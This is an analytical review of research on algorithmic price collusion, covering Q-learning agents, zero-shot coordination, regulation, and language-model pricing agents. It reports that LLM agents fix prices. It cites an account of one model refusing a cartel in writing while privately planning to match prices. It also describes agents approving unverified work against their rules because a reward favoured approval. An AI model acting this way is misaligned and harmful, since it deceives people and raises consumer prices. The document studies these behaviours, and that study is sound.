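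| Result | Estimate (95% interval) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of keeping one partner on the profit index | +0.27 (0.20 to 0.35) | Registered, main test |
| Effect on punishment, in price steps summed over rounds | +1.48 (−1.50 to 4.75) | Registered, inconclusive |
| Change in profit index when a kept-partner agent meets a non-partner | −0.18 (−0.28 to −0.08) | Registered |
| Effect on the price index | +0.17 (0.12 to 0.22) | Added later |
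| Effect on the profit index at the end, prices hidden | +0.52 (0.42 to 0.62) | Added later |
| Effect on the profit index at the end, prices visible | +0.15 (−0.13 to 0.46) | Added later |

Most of the high prices in the hidden-price runs were easy to exploit. In a later analysis, Arslan and colleagues found that a cut of four price steps was immediately profitable and drew no response in 80% of tests on agents with one partner. Spontaneous coupling, in which two agents' profit estimates rise and fall together, may explain why prices rose anyway, but the follow-up tests don't establish that it did.

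### The test with an unfamiliar opponent

After training, Arslan and colleagues froze the policies and swapped partners within each run, so that an agent that had trained only with B, for example, now faced C. The profit index of agents that had trained with only one partner fell by 0.18 on average.

The index fell by 0.33 where agents could see their rivals' prices, but by only 0.02 where prices were hidden. The hidden-price result supports Eschenbaum and colleagues' finding, because the agents in both studies saw only their own last price. It also suggests that the design can produce fairly high profits at a cost of 1, where Eschenbaum and colleagues' agents did less well.

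The test can't show why the agents lost profit. An agent might do worse against C because it had adapted to B, or because any agent does worse against a rival it has never met. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to test whether agents that had not specialized in one partner lose less against a stranger. Swapping changed the reshuffled agents' index by only about 0.01, but they can't provide this comparison because each had already met the other three in training.

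Arslan and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with plain Q-learners, using opponents from separate runs. Where prices were visible, agents that had kept one partner lost 0.28 and reshuffled agents lost 0.18. At face value, about two thirds of the loss for agents with one partner comes from meeting anyone new. But the difference of 0.10 has an interval from −0.07 to 0.26, so these agents may lose much more than reshuffled agents or no more. The researchers had predicted that agents with one partner would lose more, and the prediction failed by the rule they had set in advance.

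Training with three partners therefore did not prepare agents well for a fourth. Their index also had less room to fall, because it had averaged 0.42 over training, compared with 0.68 for agents with one partner.

Longer training might change this. In an exploratory run of a million rounds with visible prices, reshuffled agents reached an average index of 0.79, close to the 0.86 of agents with one partner. They had evidently learned to keep profits high with three different rivals. The test against true strangers used agents with only 8,000 rounds of training, so it is not known whether the longer-trained agents would do better.

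### Training against many partners

Researchers who study cooperative games have worked on this problem for years under the name zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a partner without having trained together. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) credits Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, with making agents rely less on arbitrary conventions. During training, Other-Play randomly relabels interchangeable parts of the game, so conventions that depend on the labels stop working.

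That would probably help little in pricing, because prices such as 1.78 and 1.50 are not interchangeable, so there is almost nothing to relabel except which firm is which. Two agents could still learn incompatible ways of returning to a high price.

Fictitious co-play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, is easier to apply to pricing. As *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes it, the method trains several pairs of agents from different random seeds and saves copies from the start, middle and end of training. A new agent then trains with all the saved copies, which include skilled and unskilled partners.

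Later work casts doubt on whether training with varied partners is enough. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trained agents with an unusually varied set of partners in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and the agents coordinated worse with strangers. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found that partner variety often fails to produce reliable coordination. They got better results by blocking off parts of the game during training, which exposes agents to a wider range of situations.

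Another option is to vary the training environment. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes work by Jha and colleagues in which a single agent practiced with itself in many generated environments and became better at coordinating with unseen partners. In pricing, that would mean training across many combinations of cost and demand. Eschenbaum and colleagues note that their framework could include this, but they did not try it.

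In Overcooked, both players share one score, so an agent that learns to do well with many partners has learned to cooperate with them. But a pricing agent earns its own profit, and its best reply to a mixed group of rivals may be to undercut most of them. Training against half-trained rivals that price almost at random would push an agent toward a price of about 1.58, the best reply to such play. Rivals that matched every price cut would instead give the agent good reason to keep its price high.

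A firm that wanted a collusive agent would therefore have to choose the agent's training partners carefully, and the choice would work only if real rivals behaved like those partners. Fictitious co-play and its successors don't appear to have been tried in pricing markets. Arslan and colleagues' reshuffled agents are only a rough substitute, because they learned alongside one another, whereas fictitious co-play trains a new agent against a fixed collection of partners.

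### Choosing an algorithm with rivals in mind

A firm can also choose its algorithm based on what its rivals are likely to use. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) treats this choice as a game between two firms. Each firm picks a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor for its Q-learning agent, with ten options for each. That gives 1,000 possible settings per firm and a million combinations, and the researchers simulated each combination 40 times. The firms sell identical products that cost nothing to make, and the one with the lower price gets every customer. Each firm's payoff is its average profit over 40,000 rounds, including the rounds spent learning.

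Only one combination of settings was an equilibrium, where neither firm could earn more by changing its own settings. In it, both firms use a learning rate of 0.12, explore in about 28% of rounds and set a discount factor of 0.22. The resulting prices fluctuate and are only slightly above the competitive level. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that steady high prices require the designers to coordinate their settings, and they call this coordination "orchestration".

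The simulations by Carissimo and colleagues support a narrower conclusion, because every setting the firms could choose has a constant exploration rate. This rules out the declining exploration that produces high prices in the standard experiments. The agents also learn from scratch in the market. When Carissimo and colleagues instead scored only what the agents had learned by the end, the equilibrium discount factor rose from 0.22 to 0.99. The best settings therefore depend heavily on whether a firm's agent learns in the market or mostly beforehand in simulation.

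Luo and colleagues studied firms that train their agents beforehand, and found equilibria with substantial collusion when the firms had equal costs. In one, both firms start with policies that colluded with their training partners, then update those policies quickly. Collusion also survived when the firms had a finer choice of learning rates, so it did not require them to choose exactly the same rate.

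The agents' initial profit estimates still mattered. Luo and colleagues had set them optimistically. When firms could choose between optimistic and more cautious estimates, the equilibrium strategies all used the cautious ones, and profits were lower. Firms might therefore need a shared expectation of cooperation, even if they don't need to agree on every setting.

High prices can also last for a while when every firm chooses its algorithm selfishly, even if the market is certain to become competitive in the end. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a market with two possible prices. Each algorithm gradually shifts toward whichever price earns more, and each firm chooses only how fast its algorithm learns.

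In their example, each firm earns 8 if both charge the high price and loses 1 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 9 and the other loses 3. Choosing the low price therefore gains a firm 1 against a high-price rival and 2 against a low-price rival, so a firm that moves quickly to the low price gives its rival a stronger reason to follow. If both firms start by charging the high price 90% of the time and the rival's learning rate is 1, a firm earns the most with a learning rate of about 0.91, and less if it learns faster.

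The standard test market has the same feature if firms can charge only the Nash or the monopoly price. By the demand formula, choosing the Nash price over the monopoly price raises a firm's profit by 0.030 if its rival charges the monopoly price and by 0.105 if its rival charges the Nash price. An equilibrium with slow learning requires a further condition on profits, and the theorem doesn't explain how prices became high. It does show that competition may not return quickly even when firms choose their software independently and in their own interest.

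### Should regulators watch for coordination on design?

Eschenbaum and colleagues argue that if agents trained separately usually fail to collude, the greater danger may lie in what firms do before their software reaches the market. Rivals could settle on broad features, such as what an agent observes, and then each train their own agent. The law limits how closely competitors may cooperate, so any shared design would have to be simple enough to work without joint training.

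Carissimo and colleagues would go further and make the legality of pricing software depend on how firms chose its settings. A firm would have to show that it had tuned its algorithm to maximize its own profit, given what its rivals were using. They are particularly concerned about online platforms that supply pricing software to competing sellers, because a platform can set all the algorithms at once.

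Similar designs don't prove an agreement. Eschenbaum and colleagues suggest that pricing specialists may know their competitors' work and that an industry may develop a common view of the best approach. Firms could then end up with compatible software without any contact that a regulator could prohibit.

Requiring each firm to maximize its own profit has the opposite weakness, since software could meet the requirement and still keep prices high. The firms in Askenazi-Golan and colleagues' model would meet it, as would those in Luo and colleagues' collusive equilibria, at least within the choices they were given. The requirement would more easily catch agents that see only their own price. A firm can usually earn more by undercutting a rival that uses such an agent, so two firms that both keep them are each giving up profit.

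Carissimo and colleagues also propose a way to detect orchestration from prices alone. They check whether prices fluctuate and stay similar near the bottom of the range, as in their equilibrium, and treat other patterns as a departure from it. But two firms that always charged the competitive price would also fail this test, because their prices wouldn't fluctuate. Carissimo and colleagues also assume that the firms use Q-learning, though they acknowledge that nobody knows which algorithms companies use.

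Evidence from inside the software could be more useful. Luo and colleagues found that agents trained together could exceed a profit index of 0.8 with little or no further updating, whereas agents trained separately had to adapt first. They suggest this difference could help reveal earlier coordination. But an investigator would need the agents' update records, and a single supplier could produce the same pattern by training its clients' agents together.

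Regulators could also try to break up pairs of agents that already keep prices high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that entry, rotation or retraining would disrupt coordination between frozen policies, though agents that keep learning could recover. Arslan and colleagues say rotation might be possible in online marketplaces, because some platforms decide which sellers face each other. They don't claim that rotation would be effective or free of drawbacks, and it could not work for petrol stations, whose locations determine their rivals.

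In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning algorithms that punish price cuts. Such a ban would miss agents that can't see their rivals' prices. Arslan and colleagues argue that a check for profitable price cuts would catch most of the high prices in their runs with hidden prices. An investigator would need to know only what a firm could have earned by charging less, not whether its rival would have retaliated.

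## Do language-model agents keep prices high against different or additional rivals?

Language-model agents often keep prices high against different or additional rivals, and which models are in the market seems to matter more than whether they differ. A large language model can keep prices high with a smaller one, and some mixtures of models from different AI companies earn higher profits than the same models do against copies of themselves. Extra sellers slow coordination, but they lower prices by less than the published figures suggest. In every controlled test so far, though, the different or additional rival was present from the first period, so none shows whether language models that already collude would continue to do so after a newcomer arrived.

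### Agents that need no training in the market

A large language model learns to continue text by training on huge collections of documents, and its developer then trains it to follow instructions. A pricing agent built on one can start work immediately. Each period, the software sends the model a prompt containing the agent's aim, its costs and the recent market history, and the model returns a price. The agent carries only text from one period to the next: a list of past prices and profits, and usually its own notes.

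A language-model agent therefore resembles both a frozen agent and a learning one, because its internal settings stay fixed but its behavior can change as the history grows. It can respond to a price it has never seen, and a third seller only adds a column to the history. The Q-learning rematches moved experienced agents to new rivals, whereas the studies below start every language model with an empty history and vary the rivals it faces.

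### Two GPT-4 sellers and two prompts

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 into the standard test market for 300 periods. They chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that found the best price when it was the only seller. Each agent received the last 100 periods of both firms' prices and its own sales and profits, but not the demand formula or the fact that its rival was software.

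In every prompt, Fish and colleagues told the agent that its top priority was the user's long-run profit. In one version, here called the profit prompt, they also told the agent to avoid actions that undermine profitability. In the other, the undercutting prompt, they invited risky or aggressive experiments and noted that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales. They ran each version 21 times and measured the last 50 periods.

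Both prompts led to supracompetitive prices. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69, a price index of 0.48. With the profit prompt, prices were clearly higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. When asked whether charging less than a competitor typically sells more, the agents with the profit prompt answered yes in all 20 trials, so a lack of that information doesn't explain their high prices.

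Fish and colleagues then changed the market in several ways, starting new runs each time:

- **Noise.** Demand varied at random from period to period, and prices stayed high. The shocks were tiny, moving the benchmark prices by no more than 0.1%, so this was a mild test.
- **Unequal demand.** One firm's product quality rose from 2 to 2.75. Both firms still charged more than their own Nash prices, and the better product cost more.
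- **Mixed agents.** One agent had the profit prompt and its rival the undercutting prompt. Both charged supracompetitive prices, but the agent with the profit prompt charged less than it did against its own kind. It also charged more than its rival and earned less.
- **A newer model.** In February 2026, two agents built on GPT-5.2 and given the profit prompt charged 1.79 on average, a price index of 0.70. Their profit index was only 0.43.

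The last pair of numbers is odd, because two firms that both charged 1.79 would score about 0.89 on profits. Prices must have varied a lot between runs or between sellers, so the average price overstates how well GPT-5.2 colluded.

The most relevant test is the mixed-agent check, in which an agent faced a rival with different instructions. Prices were lower but still high, and the more aggressive seller earned the larger profit.

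### Different aims, data and algorithms

Keppo and colleagues, who ran the frozen Q-learning test described earlier, also ran experiments with sellers that differed from each other. Their agents used a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 periods per run. A run ended early, and counted as converged, once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods. A run could therefore converge at either high or low prices.

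The table gives Keppo and colleagues' results, with the price index added.

| Sellers | Price | Above the Nash price | Index on prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 0.73 |
| Larger and smaller model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% | 0.67 |
| Patient and short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 0.32 |
| Full data and limited data | 1.58 | 7% | 0.23 |
| Language model and Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% | 0.24 |
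| Language model and frozen Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% | 0.07 |
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | 0% | 0 |

**Patience.** The prompt gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted ones a discount factor of 0. Keppo and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model in which both firms use grim trigger, which punishes undercutting forever. Keeping to the high price then pays only if

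$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi_D-\pi_C}{\pi_D-\pi_N}$$

Here $\pi_C$ is the profit from colluding, $\pi_N$ is the Nash profit, and $\pi_D$ is the profit from dropping to the Nash price while the rival stays high. Their model uses a simpler demand formula, but with the test market's profits when collusion is at the monopoly price ($\pi_D = 0.368$, $\pi_C = 0.337$ and $\pi_N = 0.223$), the threshold is about 0.21. The theory predicts no collusion in a mixed pair because only the patient agent can meet this threshold, which it does easily.

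Prices were nevertheless 10% above Nash. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the patient agent kept its price at 1.65 and wrote that this avoided a price war. The short-sighted agent planned to price slightly below its rival and settled at 1.60. A seller that cared only about the current period would charge about 1.55 if its rival charged 1.65, so much of the short-sighted agent's high price is an ordinary response to its rival's high price.

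The mixed pair's 10% is close to halfway between the 22% of two patient agents and the 0% of two short-sighted ones. This would be expected if each short-sighted agent lowered prices by about the same amount regardless of its rival, so the results don't show that diversity in time horizons itself disrupts coordination, as the researchers conclude.

**Data.** In the next pairing, one agent saw its rival's past prices and the other saw only its own prices, sales and profits. If the poorly informed firm notices a price cut with probability $\rho$, the condition for the well-informed firm becomes

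$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi_D-\pi_C}{\pi_D-\pi_C+\rho\,(\pi_C-\pi_N)}$$

With the same profits, the threshold rises from 0.21 to 0.73 when $\rho$ falls from 1 to 0.1. The well-informed firm should be the one that cheats, and it did so in the run described. It settled at a price of 1.55 against its rival's 1.60, and wrote in its reasoning that because the rival's price was steady, it could gain customers by undercutting it slightly.

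But the poorly informed agent had chosen 1.60 in the second round, citing its lack of data, and then stayed there, so the well-informed agent had no high price to undercut. No test paired two poorly informed agents, so the low prices may come from missing data rather than unequal data. Arslan and colleagues' Q-learning agents still earned high profits with lasting partners when the rival's price was hidden.

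Each Q-learner had trained with another Q-learner before it faced the language model, which was new to the market. Keppo and colleagues argue that the Q-learner couldn't interpret the language model's prices as an offer to cooperate. The language model wrote that it was holding its price at 1.59 to encourage a predictable market, then cut it to 1.51 to match its rival.

That reasoning fits the explanation, but frozen Q-learners also fail to keep prices high against unfamiliar Q-learners, so the low prices are weak evidence about language models in particular. The Q-learner that kept learning also had only 1,000 rounds, while Calvano and colleagues' rematched agents recovered over 40,000.

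The two prices in the table are also low estimates. These runs never converged, so Keppo and colleagues report the lower of the two sellers' prices in the final round. They describe coordination as entirely disrupted, but by this measure the language model and the learning Q-learner still ended 8% above the Nash price, slightly higher than the pair with unequal data.

Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one barely lowered prices, though the mixed pair took 458 rounds to converge, compared with 195 for two large models. Keppo and colleagues interpret the larger model as a leader and the smaller one as a follower. In the run they describe, the larger model changed its price 48 times in the first 344 rounds and wrote about avoiding price wars 97 times, while the smaller one changed its price 83 times and wrote about matching its rival.

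The larger model was steadier, but whether it led is debatable. Once the smaller model had settled between 1.80 and 1.85, the larger one dropped to 1.75 to win more customers. The small model was never paired with a copy of itself, so the slow convergence could also be how it normally behaves.

These explanations are all based on passages from one representative run per pairing. Keppo and colleagues treat these passages as suggestive, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its price.

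They also repeated some pairings with GPT-5-mini, a newer OpenAI model, in five runs each, and read the results as support for the same pattern. Two patient agents charged 2.31, a patient and a short-sighted one charged 2.00, and a pair with unequal data charged 2.09. Prices were lower when the agents differed, but 2.31 is so far above the monopoly price that two firms charging it would have a profit index of only 0.14, compared with 0.96 at 2.00 and 0.83 at 2.09. The unlike agents therefore probably colluded more profitably than the identical ones.

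The short-sighted GPT-5-mini pairs are equally hard to interpret as a competitive baseline, because they charged 1.05, barely above cost, when either firm could have more than tripled its immediate profit by charging about 1.33.

### Three, four and five sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient agents, all built on the larger DeepSeek model, and report prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level. However, they used the Nash price for two sellers as the competitive level in every market. Adding sellers lowers the Nash price and raises the monopoly price, so each market needs its own benchmarks, which can be calculated from the demand formula.

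| Sellers | Price | Nash price | Monopoly price | Published rise | Rise over own Nash price | Index on prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price. That price is a round number, which may be why the three agents settled on it so easily. Four sellers colluded less than two did, but their prices were the same percentage above the competitive level.

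The five-seller runs never converged. The published figure is again the lowest price in the final round, and even that was about 15% above the Nash price for five sellers. The convergence rule is also harder to meet with more sellers, because all five prices have to stay within 5% of one another. These runs therefore show that five agents failed to agree on a price, but not that they competed.

Keppo and colleagues attribute the decline to growing uncertainty about what the other sellers will do, and the agents' written reasoning is consistent with this. With three sellers, an agent called $2.00 optimal because it matched competitors' prices. With four, the agents wrote about testing prices, and with five, about being undercut. The explanation is plausible, but a few quotations per market aren't enough to tell whether the decline came from uncertainty or from a stronger temptation to cut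 prices.

Each market size was a separate set of runs in which all the competitors started together. Although the paper describes a fourth competitor as entering the market, no run added a competitor to a market where three agents were already charging $2.00.

### A third seller that prices at random

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, added a much simpler competitor. Two agents built on the model DeepSeek-V3.1 and given Fish and colleagues' prompts competed from the start with a third firm. Each period, that firm picked a random price between about 1.43 and 1.52, regardless of what the others charged.

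Even a passive third firm takes customers, so the two-firm benchmarks no longer apply. Garra calculated the price at which neither language-model firm would gain by changing its own price, given the third firm's random draws. That price was 1.389, down from 1.473 with two firms alone. The price that would maximize the two firms' joint profit fell further, from 1.925 to 1.563.

| Prompt | Price without third seller | Index on prices | Price with third seller | Index on prices, new benchmarks |
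|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit prompt | 1.730 | 0.57 | 1.325 | −0.37 |
| Undercutting prompt | 1.398 | −0.17 | 1.290 | −0.57 |

Each row comes from seven runs with the third seller and seven without. No run with the third seller ended above the new Nash price under either prompt.

Garra cautions that adding a newcomer can lower prices through ordinary competition as well as by breaking up collusion. A rough calculation separates the two effects for the profit prompt. If the agents had colluded as much as before, with an index of 0.57 on the new scale, they would have charged about 1.49. Ordinary competition would therefore account for roughly 60% of the fall in price from 1.730 to 1.325, and the remaining drop of 0.16 needs some other explanation.

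Disrupted coordination could be part of the explanation. Agents with the profit prompt tended to follow each other's price changes when there was no third seller, but their response to each other was statistically indistinguishable from zero when there was one.

Yet at 1.325, either firm could have earned more immediately by charging about 1.38, so the agents had not simply gone back to competing. The agents with the undercutting prompt were already pricing below Nash before the third seller was added, so on average they had no collusion to break up. This model seems prone to charging too little, which makes it a poor guide to how a newcomer would affect agents that collude well. A cleaner test would change demand in a two-seller market until its benchmarks fell by the same amount, then compare the prices there with these.

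### Models from different companies

Firms that buy pricing software from different suppliers may end up with different models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested mixtures of models in the standard market with four sellers. The study used the cheapest available versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum and a shortened form of the profit prompt. Lee ran every single-model market, every two-and-two mixture and one market with all four models. Each ran 20 times for 200 periods, and again all the sellers started together.

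| Market | Index on profits | Average of its single-model markets | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | | 19 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | | 14 |
| GPT | −0.15 | | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 |
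| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 |

Sellers in the GPT market charged 2.62 on average, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and lost customers to the outside good, so the market's negative score doesn't mean that they competed. Their prices drifted for all 200 periods, and two GPT sellers in a market of four were usually enough to keep the other two sellers' prices from settling too.

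Mixing different models in a market did not lower profits in general. Profits averaged 0.31 in the mixed markets and 0.40 in the single-model markets, a gap that could easily be chance. The particular mix of models did matter. DeepSeek sellers competed fairly hard among themselves but ended up at high prices when they shared a market with Gemini.

Lee traces this to the first 30 periods. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, whoever the rivals were. Prices then fell quickly, and after that Gemini and Claude almost stopped changing theirs. Prices in markets with a Gemini seller started higher and tended to settle higher. But in the market with all four models, half of the runs ended near the Nash profit despite having one Gemini seller.

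This account fits the price paths, but the evidence for each mixture is weak. None of the seven differences from the single-model average is statistically significant on Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons. The drop in the four-model market is the most reliable, because it was almost the same size in two separate batches of runs and remained significant on a second test.

Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when it shared a market with either, but more than GPT. In the markets Gemini shared with DeepSeek, it charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. This difference shifted profit from Gemini to DeepSeek equal to about a quarter of the gap between Nash and monopoly profit. After period 30, Gemini sellers that had just been undercut lowered their price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%.

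That is a weak defense against a newcomer. A firm that entered such a settled market at a slightly lower price could probably have taken customers for some time before anyone reacted. In the four-seller market, a firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. But Gemini and Claude responded to more than half of new undercuts during the first 30 periods, and a newcomer might set off that kind of adjustment again, though Lee didn't test this.

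Mixing models also made little difference by itself to collusion in a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), as Lee describes it. Pairs of models chose quantities instead of prices, and models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

### Simulated shops run by stronger models

The controlled experiments with mixed markets used small or cheap models. Evidence on stronger models comes mostly from Vending-Bench Arena, a contest run by the AI-testing company Andon Labs, where several models each manage a simulated vending machine at the same location. The models can email one another and openly agree on prices, which the experiments above did not allow.

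Several language-model agents have kept prices high against different or additional rivals. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, though less than its predecessors. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the newer Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT 5.5. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that in Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. In one case, Fable 5 refused an invitation to a cartel in writing while privately planning to match its competitors' prices.

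Agreements between different models don't necessarily last. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The models began coordinating prices once they learned that they would share a busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the models knew their rivals were AI systems but not which ones, and that GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000.

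These contests show that strong models from different companies will try to fix prices when they can talk. They are much less informative about how high prices stay, because the shops also differ in stock, suppliers and negotiating skill, and the published accounts don't give the competitive price needed to calculate a collusion index. GPT-5.6 Sol may have won because it broke the agreement or for an unrelated reason.

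## Does a language-model agent go on colluding when its partner or its reward is gone?

A language-model agent often goes on colluding after its partner or its reward is gone, provided it keeps its record of the earlier collusion. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) provides the main evidence, but its main task has agents check each other's work rather than set prices. The main pricing experiments with language models never replaced a seller partway through a run.

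In Cahyono's task, two agents repeatedly approve or reject each other's work. Their rules forbid approving work without complete records, which are too long to send, but a reward usually favors approval. An episode counts as collusive when both agents approve. Pairs that never received the reward never colluded.

Cahyono saved each pair's history once it had colluded twice, then resumed it several times, changing one thing each time. The study used 45 histories, 15 each from OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Most versions ran for five more episodes. Only pairs that had colluded twice within ten episodes were eligible, so the results may overstate how likely slower pairs would be to keep colluding.

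### Stopping the reward

The table gives the share of episodes in which both agents approved after each change.

| Change to the saved history | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for approving | 66% | 100% | 98% |
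| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, past chat deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, private reflections deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reward stops, reasons for past verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Telling the agents that the reward had stopped made little difference to DeepSeek and Gemini. GPT-6-Luna colluded less in 8 of its 15 histories, which is not a statistically significant change. The agents' instructions still asked them to maximize reward, but deleting that request as well left GPT-6-Luna's collusion at 59%.

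This persistence may depend on the task. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, the agents searched databases instead of checking code. The agents kept colluding in 12 of 25 episodes after an unannounced stop, but in only 1 of 25 when they were told about the stop.

### Replacing one partner

Cahyono also stopped the reward and wiped one agent's memory, in effect replacing it with a newcomer. The remaining agent still approved unverified work in 73% of its decisions with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. The newcomer never did, so the pair's collusion ended. Telling GPT-6-Luna's remaining agent that its partner was new did not change its approval rate, and the agent never mentioned the replacement in its reasons.

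Table-based pricing agents also lose their joint result when they meet strangers, but their behavior depends much more on the partner they trained with. The task may explain part of the difference. Once the reward has stopped, Cahyono's agents lose nothing by approving alone. In the standard test market, a seller that keeps charging 1.775 while its rival charges the Nash price earns 0.163 a period, less than the 0.223 it would earn by charging the Nash price too. A pricing agent would therefore have a reason to stop.

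Collusion often formed again when the agents were still rewarded. Within five episodes, pairs of one experienced and one fresh agent had colluded twice in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, 15 of 15 with DeepSeek and 13 of 15 with Gemini. When both agents were fresh, the counts were 2, 15 and 4 out of 15. Keeping one experienced agent therefore sped up the return of collusion in GPT-6-Luna and Gemini. DeepSeek pairs colluded in every run either way, so this measure could not show a speedup. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the new partner was a different model.

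The newcomers seem to have learned mostly from the reward rather than from their partners. Gemini was the only model whose newcomers approved clearly more often when paired with an experienced agent (49% of decisions) than fresh agents did when paired with each other (22%).

### The pricing pilot

Cahyono tried the same method on pricing, running GPT-6-Luna in five standard two-seller markets for 30 periods each, with the profit prompt from Fish and colleagues. Collusion counted as formed once both sellers had charged between about 1.70 (halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices) and about 2.31 (20% above the monopoly price) in two periods. It formed in three markets. In the other two, prices stayed above the monopoly level.

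Cahyono then continued each of the three colluding markets for ten periods in each version, making 30 periods per version. Both prices were in the range in all 30 periods when both sellers stayed, in 9 when one was replaced, and in 1 when both were replaced.

Prices moved in the opposite direction from those of rematched table-based agents, although these numbers resemble the collapse seen there. Replacement sellers opened near the price ceiling named in their prompt. In Fish and colleagues' design, the ceiling is 2.34 times the monopoly price, which would be about 4.50 here. Collusion ended by this measure because the newcomer charged too much, even though no seller had started to compete.

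The remaining seller might not have changed its behavior. If it kept charging 1.80 against a rival at 4.50, it would earn about 0.55 a period, compared with 0.33 when both charged 1.80. A measure that requires both sellers to be in the range can't show whether the remaining seller's behavior changed.

The checking task works better than the pricing task because fresh agents reject unverified work, so when an experienced agent approves it, the approval can be traced to that agent's history. Fresh GPT-6-Luna sellers don't price competitively by default; they tend to charge high prices. An experienced seller that still charges a high price after its partner has gone may be trying to preserve collusion, repeating its last price out of inertia, or showing the same tendency as fresh sellers.

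Prices also showed strong inertia in a second market pilot, an auction with five buyers and five sellers. Sellers in all five sessions kept asking the last price for ten more trading hours, whatever Cahyono changed. Even sellers whose memories had been wiped did so, because they could read the public record of trades and match it. Only one session had been trading clearly above the competitive price, so the steady prices were not evidence of collusion.

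### Does the tendency sit in the text or in the model?

The notes that language-model pricing agents write for themselves affect what they charge. Fish and colleagues returned to periods 2 to 13 of their 42 original GPT-4 runs and replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, keeping the history of prices and profits the same. Across 3,024 resets, the agent's next price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run, or about 9% of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices.

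The reverse also worked. Notes that recommended undercutting lowered the next price by 0.038 on average, across 4,032 resets.

| Notes inserted | Agents with the profit prompt | Agents with the undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the rival | −0.050 | −0.025 |

Replacing the notes also erased their original contents, but that alone can't explain why one kind of note raised prices and the other lowered them. Fish and colleagues think the price-war notes had less effect with the profit prompt because those agents were already inclined to avoid price wars. The difference between the two kinds of notes' effects was similar under both prompts (0.070 and 0.083), so the prompts seem to have changed the agents' starting point more than their response to notes.

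The experiment measured only the next price, early in each run, so it doesn't show that worrying about price wars would keep prices high for hundreds of periods. Garra found that DeepSeek-V3.1 agents with the profit prompt also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. Because of the cost, Garra did not repeat the notes replacement with these agents.

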